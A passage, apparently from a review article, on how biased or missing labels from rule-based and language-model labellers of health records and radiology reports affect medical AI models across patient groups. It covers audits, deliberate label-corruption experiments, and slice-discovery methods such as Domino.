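| Unstable housing | 42.6% | 0.06 / 0.99 | 0.09 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| Financial strain | 36.1% | 0.04 / 0.97 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.54 |
| Transport barriers | 30.3% | 0.11 / 0.99 | 0.15 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 0.68 |
| Legal problems | 12.9% | 0.13 / 0.98 | 0.15 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.76 |

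For every need except financial strain, the rules rarely flagged someone without the need (specificity of at least 0.96) but missed 84–91% of the people who had it (sensitivity of at most 0.16). The housing rule flagged 74 participants, about 51 of whom had unstable housing. If a pipeline labelled the other 1,178 as negative, about 41% of those labels would be wrong.

Better software for reading notes would solve only part of this problem. A need appears in a note only if the patient mentions it and the clinician writes it down. The researchers also coded missing data as zero, so someone with no earlier visits looked the same as someone whose earlier visits had revealed no needs.

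The rules' miss rates varied by age for every need except food insecurity. Hispanic participants had higher miss rates for food insecurity and legal problems, but the study included only 94 of them. If legal problems were as common among them as in the whole sample, about 12 had a legal problem, and a rule with a sensitivity of 0.15 would find about two of those cases. Missing one more would raise the miss rate from 83% to 92%. The age comparison is more reliable because the smallest age group had 212 people.

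Both the hand-written rules and the trained model had an age gap. The model missed people aged 66 and over, the oldest group, more often than younger people for all five needs. The study also tested a short screening questionnaire that many US hospitals use, and it missed more of the oldest participants for every need except legal problems. The questionnaire relied on participants' answers rather than their medical records, so gaps in those records can't fully explain the age pattern. Older people may have answered the screening questions differently from the longer surveys, but the study was not designed to find the cause.

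### Diagnosis rules by sex and race

Sun and colleagues tested five published rules for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, and three for type 2 diabetes on records from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. They had no gold labels, so they counted a patient as a true case if most of the rules for that disease selected the patient.

The Crohn's rules selected quite different groups of patients. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts and do not depend on the majority vote.

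| Rule for Crohn's disease | Patients | Women | Black patients, as a share of Black and white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from a hospital stay or emergency visit, adults only | 3,257 | 51% | 20% |
| Code from a hospital stay or emergency visit | 1,075 | 49% | 17% |
| First code from any visit | 7,307 | 56% | 13% |
| Any code from any visit | 12,933 | 53% | 12% |
| Five diagnoses within four years | 2,154 | 52% | 13% |

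The two rules that required a hospital stay or emergency visit selected a larger share of Black patients and, generally, of men. Measured against the majority vote, these rules were also more sensitive for both groups, while the first and last of the rules without that requirement were generally more sensitive for women and white patients. Sun and colleagues suggest that men and Black patients at this hospital were more likely to be diagnosed or receive care during an emergency visit or hospital stay, while women and white patients were more likely to do so at an outpatient visit. The rules also used different lists of codes, so the type of visit may not explain the whole difference.

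The diabetes rules differed mainly in which drugs they accepted as evidence of the disease. The rule that accepted all glucose-lowering drugs, including insulin, was about equally sensitive for each sex and race. The other two excluded insulin, which Sun and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for their unequal results. But one was more sensitive for women and Black patients and the other for men and white patients, so excluding insulin can't be the whole explanation. The narrower of the two selected only about 6,200 patients, compared with more than 126,000 for each of the other diabetes rules. Most of the patients selected by the majority vote were therefore probably ones that both larger rules selected.

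A majority vote also can't reveal a group that every rule misses. All five Crohn's rules gave a lower prevalence for Black patients than for white patients. Sun and colleagues cite research suggesting that the disease is about equally common in both groups and that doctors often fail to diagnose it in Black patients. Every rule requires a diagnosis code, so an undiagnosed patient counts as negative under all five rules and under the vote.

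### Chest X-ray report labellers

Radiologists can produce better gold-standard labels for X-ray reports by reading them. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports that CheXpert's program had labelled "No Finding". The reports came from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, with about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. The Brazilian check found a similar share, 70.0%.

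Accuracy in the Boston sample differed by age, but not significantly by sex or ethnicity. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older patients' other illnesses make their reports harder for both the radiologist and the program to label.

Part of the age difference would arise even if the program read every report equally well. Suppose it gives the label "No Finding" to 95% of reports that are clear and to 20% of reports that describe an abnormality. If half of young patients' reports are clear, 83% of their "No Finding" labels will be right. If a fifth of older patients' reports are clear, 54% will be. The audit shows that these labels are less trustworthy for older patients, which matters to anyone who trains a model on them, but not that the program misreads older patients' reports more often.

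*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) measured false positives and missed findings together. Three radiologists labelled 14 findings in 692 MIMIC reports, chosen to balance age, sex, race and ethnicity, and in 3,665 reports from Indiana University. The study used these labels to test CheXpert, GPT-4, a neural network called RadReportAnnotator, and cTAKES, which combines rules with machine learning.

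| Labeller | Accuracy, Boston | Accuracy, Indiana | Age group with the most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 90.2% | 92.6% | Over 80 |
| RadReportAnnotator | 92.2% | 82.9% | Over 80 |
| cTAKES | 88.7% | 84.7% | Over 80 |
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 60–80 |

The first three labellers had an average error rate of 15.8% among patients over 80. Error rates differed significantly between age groups for every tool except RadReportAnnotator on the Boston reports. The overall accuracies look high partly because each of the 14 findings counts as correct when a labeller rightly leaves it out.

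Hegde and colleagues studied children's reports without radiologists' labels. They ran six labelling tools and used the majority answer as the reference. CheXpert and CheXbert, a neural network trained on automatic and expert labels, each matched it 56% of the time. When no answer had a majority, the reference became "uncertain", so a definite, correct answer counted as wrong. Agreement beyond chance among the six tools was 0.68 over all reports, but 0.35 after the researchers excluded reports in which every tool marked the disease as absent. The study had no adult comparison group, so it doesn't show that the tools work less well for children, but a hospital should check them before using them on children's reports.

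### When the report and the image disagree

A program can read reports correctly and still give the wrong label for an image. *CheXbert* (2020) reports that its labeller reached an F1 score of 0.798 against labels taken from reports, 0.007 below a radiologist's score. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) tested labellers against labels of the images themselves. Neither CheXpert nor CheXbert scored above 0.55, while VisualCheXbert, which was designed to predict image labels from reports, reached 0.73. The studies used different test sets, so the drop from 0.798 to 0.55 shows only roughly how much switching from report labels to image labels affects the score.

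Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists review labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the radiologists disagreed with many of them. Some such disagreements come from how a program processes the report rather than from the image. In one MIMIC report, a doctor had requested an X-ray to look for pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a history of lymphoma. The radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but CheXpert's program labelled the patient as having it. If a program often records a suspected disease as a finding, its false positives will be concentrated among patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease, such as people with cancer and a fever.

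To find out whether reports and images disagree more for some patients, researchers need labels for both and details about the patients. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) provides part of this by adding the original reports to the CheXpert images, along with each patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance type and need for an interpreter. Researchers could use the interpreter data to check whether labels are less accurate for patients who don't share a language with their doctors.

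### Language models as labellers

Language models usually label clinical text more accurately than keyword rules. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* (Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 13 facts from Stanford's clinical notes, such as depression, homelessness and liver disease, and on five findings from chest X-ray reports. The models received only passages that contained relevant terms. Their average F1 scores on the notes ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, and GPT-4 scored highest. All six did better on average than weak supervision with text patterns. These models are now old, and in Yamagishi's 2026 study of chest CT reports, radiologists usually sided with the newer GPT-5.4 when it disagreed with the existing labels.

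In the 2024 audit, GPT-4's highest error rate was 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80, while the other three tools averaged 15.8% for patients over 80. The age gap therefore appears to be smaller with GPT-4 and to affect a younger group, but it did not disappear.

This comparison is limited because GPT-4's accuracy on the Boston reports covers only 7,336 of the 9,688 labels, and the missing quarter may have been harder than the rest. The 8.3% error rate given for GPT-4's worst age group also may not be comparable with the 15.8%. It is lower than GPT-4's overall error rate of 8.4% on those 7,336 labels, so it probably comes from the Indiana reports, where the overall rate was 5.7%. Current models could also have a different pattern of errors.

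Even an accurate language model can't recover what a record leaves out, and it may also be less accurate on long records. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4 whole notes instead of only the relevant passages, its average F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Older and sicker patients tend to have longer records, so they could be affected most, but the study did not compare patient groups.

Murin's study used 15 labelling functions based on diagnosis codes, 96 based on a language model's answers, and 8 based on text patterns. It shows that a language model's labels can depend on the choice of prompt, which has nothing to do with the patient. GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 questions on 6,500 discharge summaries using three prompts, and comparing the prompts in pairs gave 24,523 disagreements. Of these, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9%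 between "yes" and "no".

Changing the model had an even larger effect than changing the prompt. With the same prompt, median agreement between GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 was between 0.32 and 0.43, compared with almost 0.7 between different prompts given to the same model. A hospital that upgrades its language model may therefore change many patients' labels without changing any rule.

The three kinds of function also differed in coverage. For acute kidney injury, the text patterns matched 3.5% of summaries, while the codes flagged 15.4% and the language model between 14.4% and 16.6%, depending on the prompt. 150 summaries had a code but no positive vote from the language model, and 103 had positive votes from all three prompts but no code. A clinician could review these 253 cases to see which patients each source misses. However, 5,226 summaries had no positive vote of any kind, and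 these would include any patients whom all the functions missed.

Murin also had the full GPT-5.4 rewrite one of the prompts so that its answers disagreed less often with those from the other two. Targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75. Automatic checks ensured that the rewritten prompt kept the same questions and permitted answers, but nothing tested whether the new answers were more accurate. A label model estimates accuracy from agreement, so a rewrite like this can raise the estimates even if the labels do not improve.

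The study measures only agreement and uses no gold labels. It does not compare patient groups, so it can't show whether the unstable labels occur mainly in one group.

### Limits of audits

Most audits check only the patients a rule has flagged. Sun and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that tested rules for identifying heart attacks. All 33 reported precision (the share of flagged patients who have the disease), but only 11 reported sensitivity and five reported specificity. A rule can have the same precision in two groups and still miss far more patients in one of them.

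Gold labels taken from the same records as the rule's labels, as in the PET/CT study, can hide such a difference. Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors have recorded it for 90 people in the first group and 60 in the second. If the rule finds 90% of the recorded cases in each group, an audit based on the records will show 90% sensitivity in both groups, although the rule finds 81 of the 100 people with the disease in the first group and 54 of the 100 in the second.

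Outcomes that don't depend on the written report can sometimes expose such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict "No Finding" from X-rays and found no significant difference between groups in how well its scores matched the CheXpert labels. But among patients with the same score, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died in hospital more often. This may point to biased labels, but death depends on much more than what an X-ray shows.

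Small groups limit even a well-designed audit. With about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity, Zhang and colleagues could detect only differences of roughly nine percentage points or more between two combinations. Audits by age, sex and race also tend to miss a gap associated with some other attribute, such as one radiologist's habitual phrasing.

The results may not hold at another hospital either. Rao and colleagues cite tests of one rule for lupus, an autoimmune disease, across several databases. Measured against a predictive model's output, the rule's sensitivity ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 and its precision from 0.24 to 0.74.

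Their own software checks for errors without gold labels by calculating how many new cases a rule finds each year by age and sex, so that researchers can compare these rates with published ones. A similar comparison suggested that the Crohn's rules were missing Black patients, which the majority vote could not have revealed. But if the published rates also count only diagnosed patients, they will be too low for the same groups, and the rule will appear to work.

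## Experiments that corrupt the labels of one patient group

Audits can find wrong labels but can't show what a model learns from them, so researchers also corrupt some labels on purpose. They take a dataset whose labels they assume to be correct, change some of the labels in one patient group, train a model on the result and test it against the original labels. They compare its results with those of a second model trained on the original labels. Because they know which labels they changed, they can attribute a difference between the two models to those errors.

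In *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 studies published between 2016 and 2023. About a third of the studies deliberately added errors to their training labels, mostly to test ways of coping with label noise.

### Marking a quarter of one group's positives as negative

Jones and colleagues trained models to detect disease in five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. They picked one group at a time (women, people aged 60 or over, non-white patients or people with darker skin) and marked a random 25% of its members with disease as negative. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals.

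Jones and colleagues measured separability by training another model to predict the group from the image. Its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal images to 0.986 for sex in the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. In the five combinations below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy fell for the affected group, and fell further as separability rose. The other group was mostly unharmed, except that men in MIMIC-CXR also lost accuracy when the women's labels were wrong. The researchers think the model learned the two sexes separately, which left it fewer cases to learn from for each.

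They also froze each trained model except for its last layer, which they retrained to predict the patient's group. Models trained on the altered labels retained more information about the group when it was easier to predict from the images. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. This fits the theoretical argument that a labelling gap itself leads a model to distinguish the groups.

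The datasets also differ in disease prevalence, which makes the link between separability and lost accuracy less certain. The last column of the table is calculated from the published prevalence figures.

| Images | Separability of each attribute | Affected group with disease | Group's labels made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | Sex 0.642, age 0.812 | 19–30% | 5–8% |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Sex 0.723, age 0.803 | 12–27% | 3–7% |
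| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | Skin tone 0.891 | 10% | 3% |
| Chest (CheXpert) | Age 0.920, race 0.936, sex 0.980 | 91–94% | 23–24% |
| Chest (MIMIC-CXR) | Age 0.930, race 0.951, sex 0.986 | 63–75% | 16–19% |

Every combination above 0.9 comes from chest X-rays, where the same 25% corrupted several times as many of the group's labels. Accuracy also counts healthy patients, so a model that missed every diseased person with darker skin would lose at most 10 points of accuracy in that group, while one that missed every diseased woman in CheXpert could lose 91. Jones and colleagues found mostly the same order of datasets when they repeated the experiment with other shares of wrong labels, but the amount of disease in each dataset also stayed the same, so the repeats don't settle whether it explains the order.

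### From a fifth of a group's positives to all of them

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, avoided the problem with accuracy by reporting sensitivity, which is calculated only from positive cases. They marked 20%, 80% and then all of one group's positives as negative, going much further than 25%. Two of their datasets were medical, and the others were tables of personal data, including US criminal records (where a "positive" is someone who does not reoffend) and census data on employment.

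| Data and affected group | Share of dataset | Separability | Group's sensitivity with 0%, 20%, 80% and 100% flipped | Other group's sensitivity, 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 46% | 0.998 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.18, 0.03 | 0.46, 0.52 |
| Skin photographs, darker skin | 14% | 0.895 | 0.61, 0.53, 0.48, 0.42 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Criminal records, African Americans | 40% | 0.694 | 0.68, 0.55, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.85, 0.22 |
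| Employment, non-white people | 11% | 0.682 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.69, 0.66 | 0.83, 0.75 |

On the chest X-rays, the share of women with disease whom the model detected fell from 44% to 3%, with no loss for men. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell only from 0.64 to 0.59 for the whole test set, so someone checking only the overall score could easily have missed the problem.

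The skin model still found 42% of the positives among people with darker skin, even though all such cases were labelled negative in training. The theory of separability may explain this. The dataset has about nine positive images of lighter skin for each one of darker skin, so a model should miss a clear case of disease only if the image's features are more than nine times as common in darker skin as in lighter skin. In the chest X-rays, the ratio of male to female positives is about 1.2, so the threshold is only 1.2. Sex can be identified almost perfectly from these images, so nearly every woman's X-ray exceeds that threshold.

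The results on the criminal records confirm the prediction that comparing groups can miss the damage when separability is low. Sensitivity fell sharply in both groups, so the difference between them only went from 17 points to 15. The employment data had similar separability but a much smaller affected group, and both groups lost far less sensitivity.

Ceccon and colleagues also tried removing the affected group from the training data. On the chest X-rays, the difference in sensitivity between men and women was 6 points after removal, compared with 40 when 80% of the women's positives were marked negative and 48 when all of them were. For skin tone, the corresponding differences were 11, 21 and 28 points. A pipeline that drops patients on whom every labelling function abstains should therefore do less harm than one that counts them as negative, at least if their disease looks much like everyone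 else's. A model can learn to recognise pneumonia in women from X-rays of men, but it may not be able to learn an atypical form of a disease from typical cases.

### Mammograms from three makes of scanner

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) kept the images and task the same and changed only which group had wrong labels. Their model classified breast tissue on mammograms as dense or not. Radiologists grade density from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and the study counted C and D as dense. It used 192,090 images, balanced between the two classes. Hologic scanners produced 89.0% of the images, GE scanners 8.3% and Fujifilm scanners 2.7%.

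The researchers corrupted the labels of one scanner group at a time, marking all images from 30% of its category C patients as not dense. They did not change category D labels because a radiologist is more likely to confuse C with B than to misjudge an extreme case. A separate model could identify each scanner's images perfectly (an area under the curve of 1.00). For comparison, the researchers also divided the images at random into three equal groups that no model could tell apart (0.50), and corrupted the labels in one.

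Stanley and colleagues counted an image as dense if its score exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 10% on a validation set (cases held back from training), once using correct validation labels and once using labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels. They always used the original test labels. The table gives the affected group's sensitivity.

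| Group with wrong labels | Trained on correct labels | Wrong training labels, correct validation labels | Wrong training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm (2.7% of images) | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE (8.3%) | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic (89.0%) | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

With correct validation labels, the two small scanner groups lost 13 to 17 points and the random third lost almost nothing. The Fujifilm errors affected about 680 images, or 0.35% of the dataset, while the errors in the random third affected more than ten times as many, so a larger number of wrong labels can't explain the larger loss in the Fujifilm group. Prevalence was also nearly the same in every group. These results are better evidence for the role of separability than Jones and colleagues' comparison across datasets.

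The model's internal representation changed in a matching way. Label errors in Fujifilm or GE images mainly moved that group's dense images towards the non-dense ones. Errors in Hologic images or the random third moved dense images from every group.

In the Fujifilm experiment, the false positive rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 0.069 to 0.013. The model gave these images lower scores in general, so the shared threshold, which depends almost entirely on Hologic images, was now too high for them. A separate threshold for Fujifilm might recover some of the lost sensitivity, but the study did not test one.

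### How biased validation labels move the threshold

When the Hologic labels were wrong, training on the same labels gave a sensitivity of 0.898 or 0.518, depending only on which labels were used to choose the threshold.

Suppose the validation set contains 1,000 dense and 1,000 non-dense Hologic images. About 900 of the dense ones are in category C, so marking 30% of those as non-dense produces 270 wrong labels. The set now has 1,270 images labelled non-dense, and the model can flag 127 of them at a 10% false positive rate.

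At the threshold that suits the correct labels, the model would flag about 100 of the truly non-dense images. It would also flag about 240 of the 270 mislabelled ones, because it still detects most dense tissue. The developer would count all 340 as false alarms, a rate of 27%, and raise the threshold until only 127 remained.

Even if all of those 127 were truly dense, the model could flag no more than 47% of the 270 mislabelled images. The mislabelled images were chosen at random from category C, so they look like the rest of it, and the model will also miss more than half of the correctly labelled C images. If it still flagged every category D image, its overall sensitivity would be about 0.52, close to the 0.518 that Stanley and colleagues measured. The developer would believe the false positive rate was 10%, but it was 1.2% on the correct labels.

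The size of the affected group determines how far the threshold moves. Errors in Fujifilm images add only about seven wrong labels per 1,000 dense images, so the threshold hardly changes and most of the damage comes from training. Errors in a random third add about 90, which was enough to reduce sensitivity to about 0.83 in all three random groups, including the two with correct labels. Similarly, when the Hologic labels were wrong, biased validation labels reduced sensitivity to 0.844 for Fujifilm and 0.828 for GE.

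Even with correct validation labels, when the Hologic training labels were wrong, the threshold moved down to suit Hologic's lower scores, and the false positive rate for GE images rose from 0.170 to 0.228.

The damage also depends on the rule for choosing the threshold. A developer who instead chose the threshold that found 90% of the labelled positives would have avoided most of the damage, because the planted errors removed positives almost at random and those that remained were fairly representative. This rule would not protect against a labelling gap, because the patients whom the functions miss are absent from the labelled positives.

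Stanley and colleagues tested a single error rate, in one direction, and their table does not show how much the results vary between training runs. The differences for Hologic are too large for that variation to matter much, but small differences, such as 0.916 against 0.910, may be due to chance.

### Training one model on different labellers' output

Planted errors are artificial, but another type of experiment uses the errors real labelling programs make. Researchers run several programs on the same reports and train the same type of image model on each set of labels.

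Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, trained models on the CheXpert images with labels from three labellers. They tested the models on 500 studies that radiologists had labelled from the images. Training on labels from VisualCheXbert, which was designed to predict image labels, gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.87 across eight findings, weighted by how common each finding was. The best result with either of the other two labellers, CheXpert and CheXbert, was 0.83.

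The results for single findings are more informative. The test set contained 253 studies with an enlarged outline of the heart and central chest. With uncertain mentions counted as negative, CheXpert's program had an F1 score of only 0.10 for this finding, so it found at most 26 of the 253. The model trained on its labels still scored 0.69, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers counted uncertain mentions as positive, the labels' F1 score rose to 0.20, but the model's score fell to 0.30, meaning it tended to rank patients without the finding above those who had it. Perhaps radiologists used uncertain phrases mostly for images with some other visible feature, and the model learned that feature instead. With VisualCheXbert's labels, which had an F1 score of 0.73, the model scored 0.85.

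For lung opacity, by contrast, better labels barely improved the model. The labels' F1 score rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the model's area under the curve rose only from 0.90 to 0.91. The accuracy of a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to the performance of a model trained on them, as Li and Cai's theory predicts.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024), in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models*, compared the older programs with a language-model labeller from 2023. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR reached a weighted average of 0.899 with CheXpert's labels, 0.912 with CheXbert's and 0.923 with the language model's. The language model also supplied the location of each finding and how certain the radiologist sounded. When the researchers left these out, treated findings described as "stable" as present and used a simpler prompt, the average was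 0.915. Most of the advantage over CheXbert therefore came from the extra information and how the training used it.

*GreenRFM* (2026) compared dropping unlabelled cases with counting them as negative, training the same image model on the official labels of the Merlin dataset of CT scans. Leaving out the uncertain and missing labels gave an area under the curve of 85.78%, and counting them as negative gave 84.39%. Training on labels from a language model, Doubao, gave 87.41%. The published agreement figures imply that about two thirds of the findings that Doubao marked as present had an uncertain or missing official label. If Doubao was mostly right, counting those labels as negative hid more disease than the official labels recorded, yet it lowered the area under the curve by only 1.4 points. Such a small loss is plausible if the uncertain and missing labels were spread widely across patients,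 because missing positives at random leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. The small average loss could also hide a large loss in one patient group.

A comparison with hand labels can give a much larger difference. In *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023), a model for collapsed lungs scored 0.934 when trained on manual labels and 0.858 when trained on labels that a rule-based program extracted from reports. The program had a sensitivity of 0.997 and a specificity of 0.991. Error rates this low would not normally reduce the score by nearly 0.08, so the two sets of training labels may have differed in some other way.

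High label accuracy alone does not show that a model is unaffected by labelling errors. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) describes a language model that labelled German reports on arm and hand X-rays with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy. The study included no comparison model trained on human labels, and the paper states that the effect of the remaining errors is unknown.

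All of these labeller comparisons report their main results by finding or by dataset, not by patient group. They show that real labelling errors carry over into image models to very different degrees, but they do not show whether the same patients are affected.

### Where planted errors differ from a labelling gap

*Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label errors whose rate depends on a patient's group from those whose rate depends on the patient's own features. Jones, Ceccon and their colleagues planted errors of the first kind, choosing patients at random within a group. A labelling function bases its vote on the patient's record, so its errors depend on the patient's features.

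This difference can hide the harm entirely. Suppose a group has 400 diseased patients and 100 of them (25%) have wrong negative labels. If those 100 are a random selection, a model that can identify both the group and the disease learns a score of about 0.75 for all 400 and, at a threshold of 0.5, flags every one. If they are the 100 mildest cases, because the labelling rule searches for words that describe severe disease, a model that can detect severity in the image learns to classify mild cases as negative and misses all 100.

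Random errors reduce the accuracy of real models somewhat, because their predictions are not certain for every patient. At an error rate of 25%, the patients at risk are those whose true probability of disease is between 0.5 and 0.67. Restricting the errors to category C, as Stanley and colleagues did, makes them more like errors that follow a rule, since it concentrates them in the less obvious cases.

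The results also depend on the error rate. Nagaraj and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong for any type of patient, as many methods for noisy labels do. The experiments with error rates of 25% or 30% stay within that limit, but a labelling gap can exceed it. The results from Ceccon and colleagues at 80% and 100% are a better guide to those cases. On the chest X-rays, flipping 20% of women's positives lowered sensitivity by 4 points, and flipping 80% lowered it by 26.

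*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests something closer to an error that follows a rule. In one experiment, the researchers shrank the outlines drawn on photographs of women's faces but not men's, and raised the share of the women's outlines they altered in steps from 0% to 100%. At 100%, every label for the women is wrong in the same way. But a shrunken outline is still mostly right, unlike a missed diagnosis.

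For these reasons, experiments with moderate, random errors probably understate how much a labelling gap harms the patients it affects. They also leave all other patients' labels correct, so the model has more good examples to learn from than labelling functions would give it.

The choice of groups may bias the results the other way. Scanner make and sex are among the easiest attributes to detect in an image. Suppose instead that a labelling function misses patients because one radiologist words reports unusually. If those patients' images look like other patients' images, the missed group resembles the random third in the mammography study more than the Fujifilm group. An image model could then recover most of the missed patients, provided they are a small share of all patients and the developer chooses the threshold using correct labels.

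Another weakness is that the experiments treat the original labels as correct. For the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images, those labels came from programs that read reports, and the experiments are meant to imitate the errors of such programs. Jones and colleagues accept that their datasets may already contain missed diagnoses, but expect these to have a smaller effect than the errors they added. The original error rate may be considerable. When Fytas and colleagues compared radiologists' labels of the same cases, 469 of the 794 findings marked positive on the images (59%) were negative in the labels taken from the reports. If such omissions are more common in one group, the comparison model has already learned some of the gap, and its misses are scored as correct against the test labels. The experiments would then underestimate the effect of the added errors.

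## Tests of methods for finding the patients a model fails

The researchers who planted label errors knew which patients to check afterwards, but a developer whose labelling functions have missed a group usually doesn't know that the group exists. Several methods search for such groups automatically, and the newest do well on photographs where the model's failures are already known. But nearly all of them look for cases where the model's predictions differ from the labels, and when a model has learned to miss the same patients as the labelling functions, its predictions match the labels.

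### Listing groups, reviewing errors and clustering

A class such as "hip fracture" covers several kinds of fracture, and a model can do badly on one of them while its overall score stays high. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) called this hidden stratification and compared three ways of looking for it.

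One way to find the patients a model fails is to list the groups in advance and have experts label each test case by group. This takes a lot of work and misses any group that nobody thought to list. Another is for a clinician to look through the model's errors for something they have in common. That requires no list, but the clinician has to notice the pattern, and a rare group may account for only a few errors. A third is to use software to cluster similar cases and compare error rates between clusters, which works only if the features it uses separate the group from other patients.

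Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the first method on X-rays of hips and limbs, and the second on chest X-rays.

| Task and measure | Group | Score in the group | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | Cervical fractures | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | Subtle fractures | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| Collapsed lung, area under the ROC curve | With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.87 |
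| Collapsed lung, area under the ROC curve | Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Abnormal limb, area under the ROC curve | Metal implants | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Abnormal limb, area under the ROC curve | Degenerative joint disease | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, made up 13% of the hip fractures. Their rarity can't fully explain the model's lower sensitivity for them, because the model found 95.7% of a type that made up only 5%.

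The chest-drain result came from a radiologist who reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

The limb X-rays come closest to showing a labelling gap. Radiologists labelled them "normal" or "abnormal" during routine work, and marked 40% of the cases with degenerative joint disease as normal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. The signs of this disease are also subtle, so a model might have done badly on it even with correct labels.

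Clustering would have helped find collapsed-lung patients without a chest drain, but not patients with degenerative joint disease. Among patients with a collapsed lung, 17% of the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, degenerative disease accounted for 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, although it made up 43% of the abnormal cases. Degenerative disease also had the least accurate labels, but one dataset isn't enough to tell whether that is why the method failed.

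The researchers also gave a random wrong label to 25% of the mountain images in a set of everyday photographs. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, but accuracy on the wider class that included them fell by only five points.

Checking results against a simple list of diagnoses can still reveal serious failures in newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for models that answer questions about chest X-rays in words. Two of the models detected no collapsed lungs. MedGemma, the most accurate model overall, found 95% of cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) but also flagged 68% of the patients without it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that other failures don't follow any attribute the hospital has recorded. Developers need some way to search for those failures.

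### How Domino searches for slices

Slice discovery is an automated search for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly. Domino, a method Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, works in three steps.

First, it places each case in an embedding space, using a network trained on pairs of inputs and texts, such as X-rays and their reports. An image therefore lies close to similar images and to words that describe it. Once the network is trained, the cases under study don't need reports.

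Next, Domino fits a mixture model, which assumes that every case belongs to one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embeddings, mix of labels and mix of predictions. If z is a case's embedding, y its label and ŷ the model's prediction, the fitted likelihood of the case is

Σⱼ P(cluster j) × P(z | cluster j) × P(y | cluster j)^γ × P(ŷ | cluster j)^γ.

The constant γ controls how much weight the labels and predictions get in the clustering. A high value favours clusters with one kind of error, such as false alarms, and a low value favours clusters whose members look alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. Domino then returns the clusters with the largest difference between the average label and the average prediction.

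Finally, it describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the most common class and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For chest X-rays, the candidate phrases came from about 160,000 pieces of text in radiology reports.

### What Domino found among planted slices

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and a known slice on which the model's accuracy was at least ten points lower. Of these settings, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used EEG recordings. To create the noisy-label slices, they chose a subgroup within each class and made each of its labels wrong with a fixed probability between 1% and 30%.

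Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Four fifths of the settings used photographs, so this figure is weak evidence of how well Domino works in medicine. The separate medical results use precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked cases in a cluster that belong to the planted slice. When several clusters partly matched a planted slice, the best match counted.

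| Data | Domino's precision-at-10 (95% confidence interval) | Best result with embeddings learned without text |
|---|---|---|
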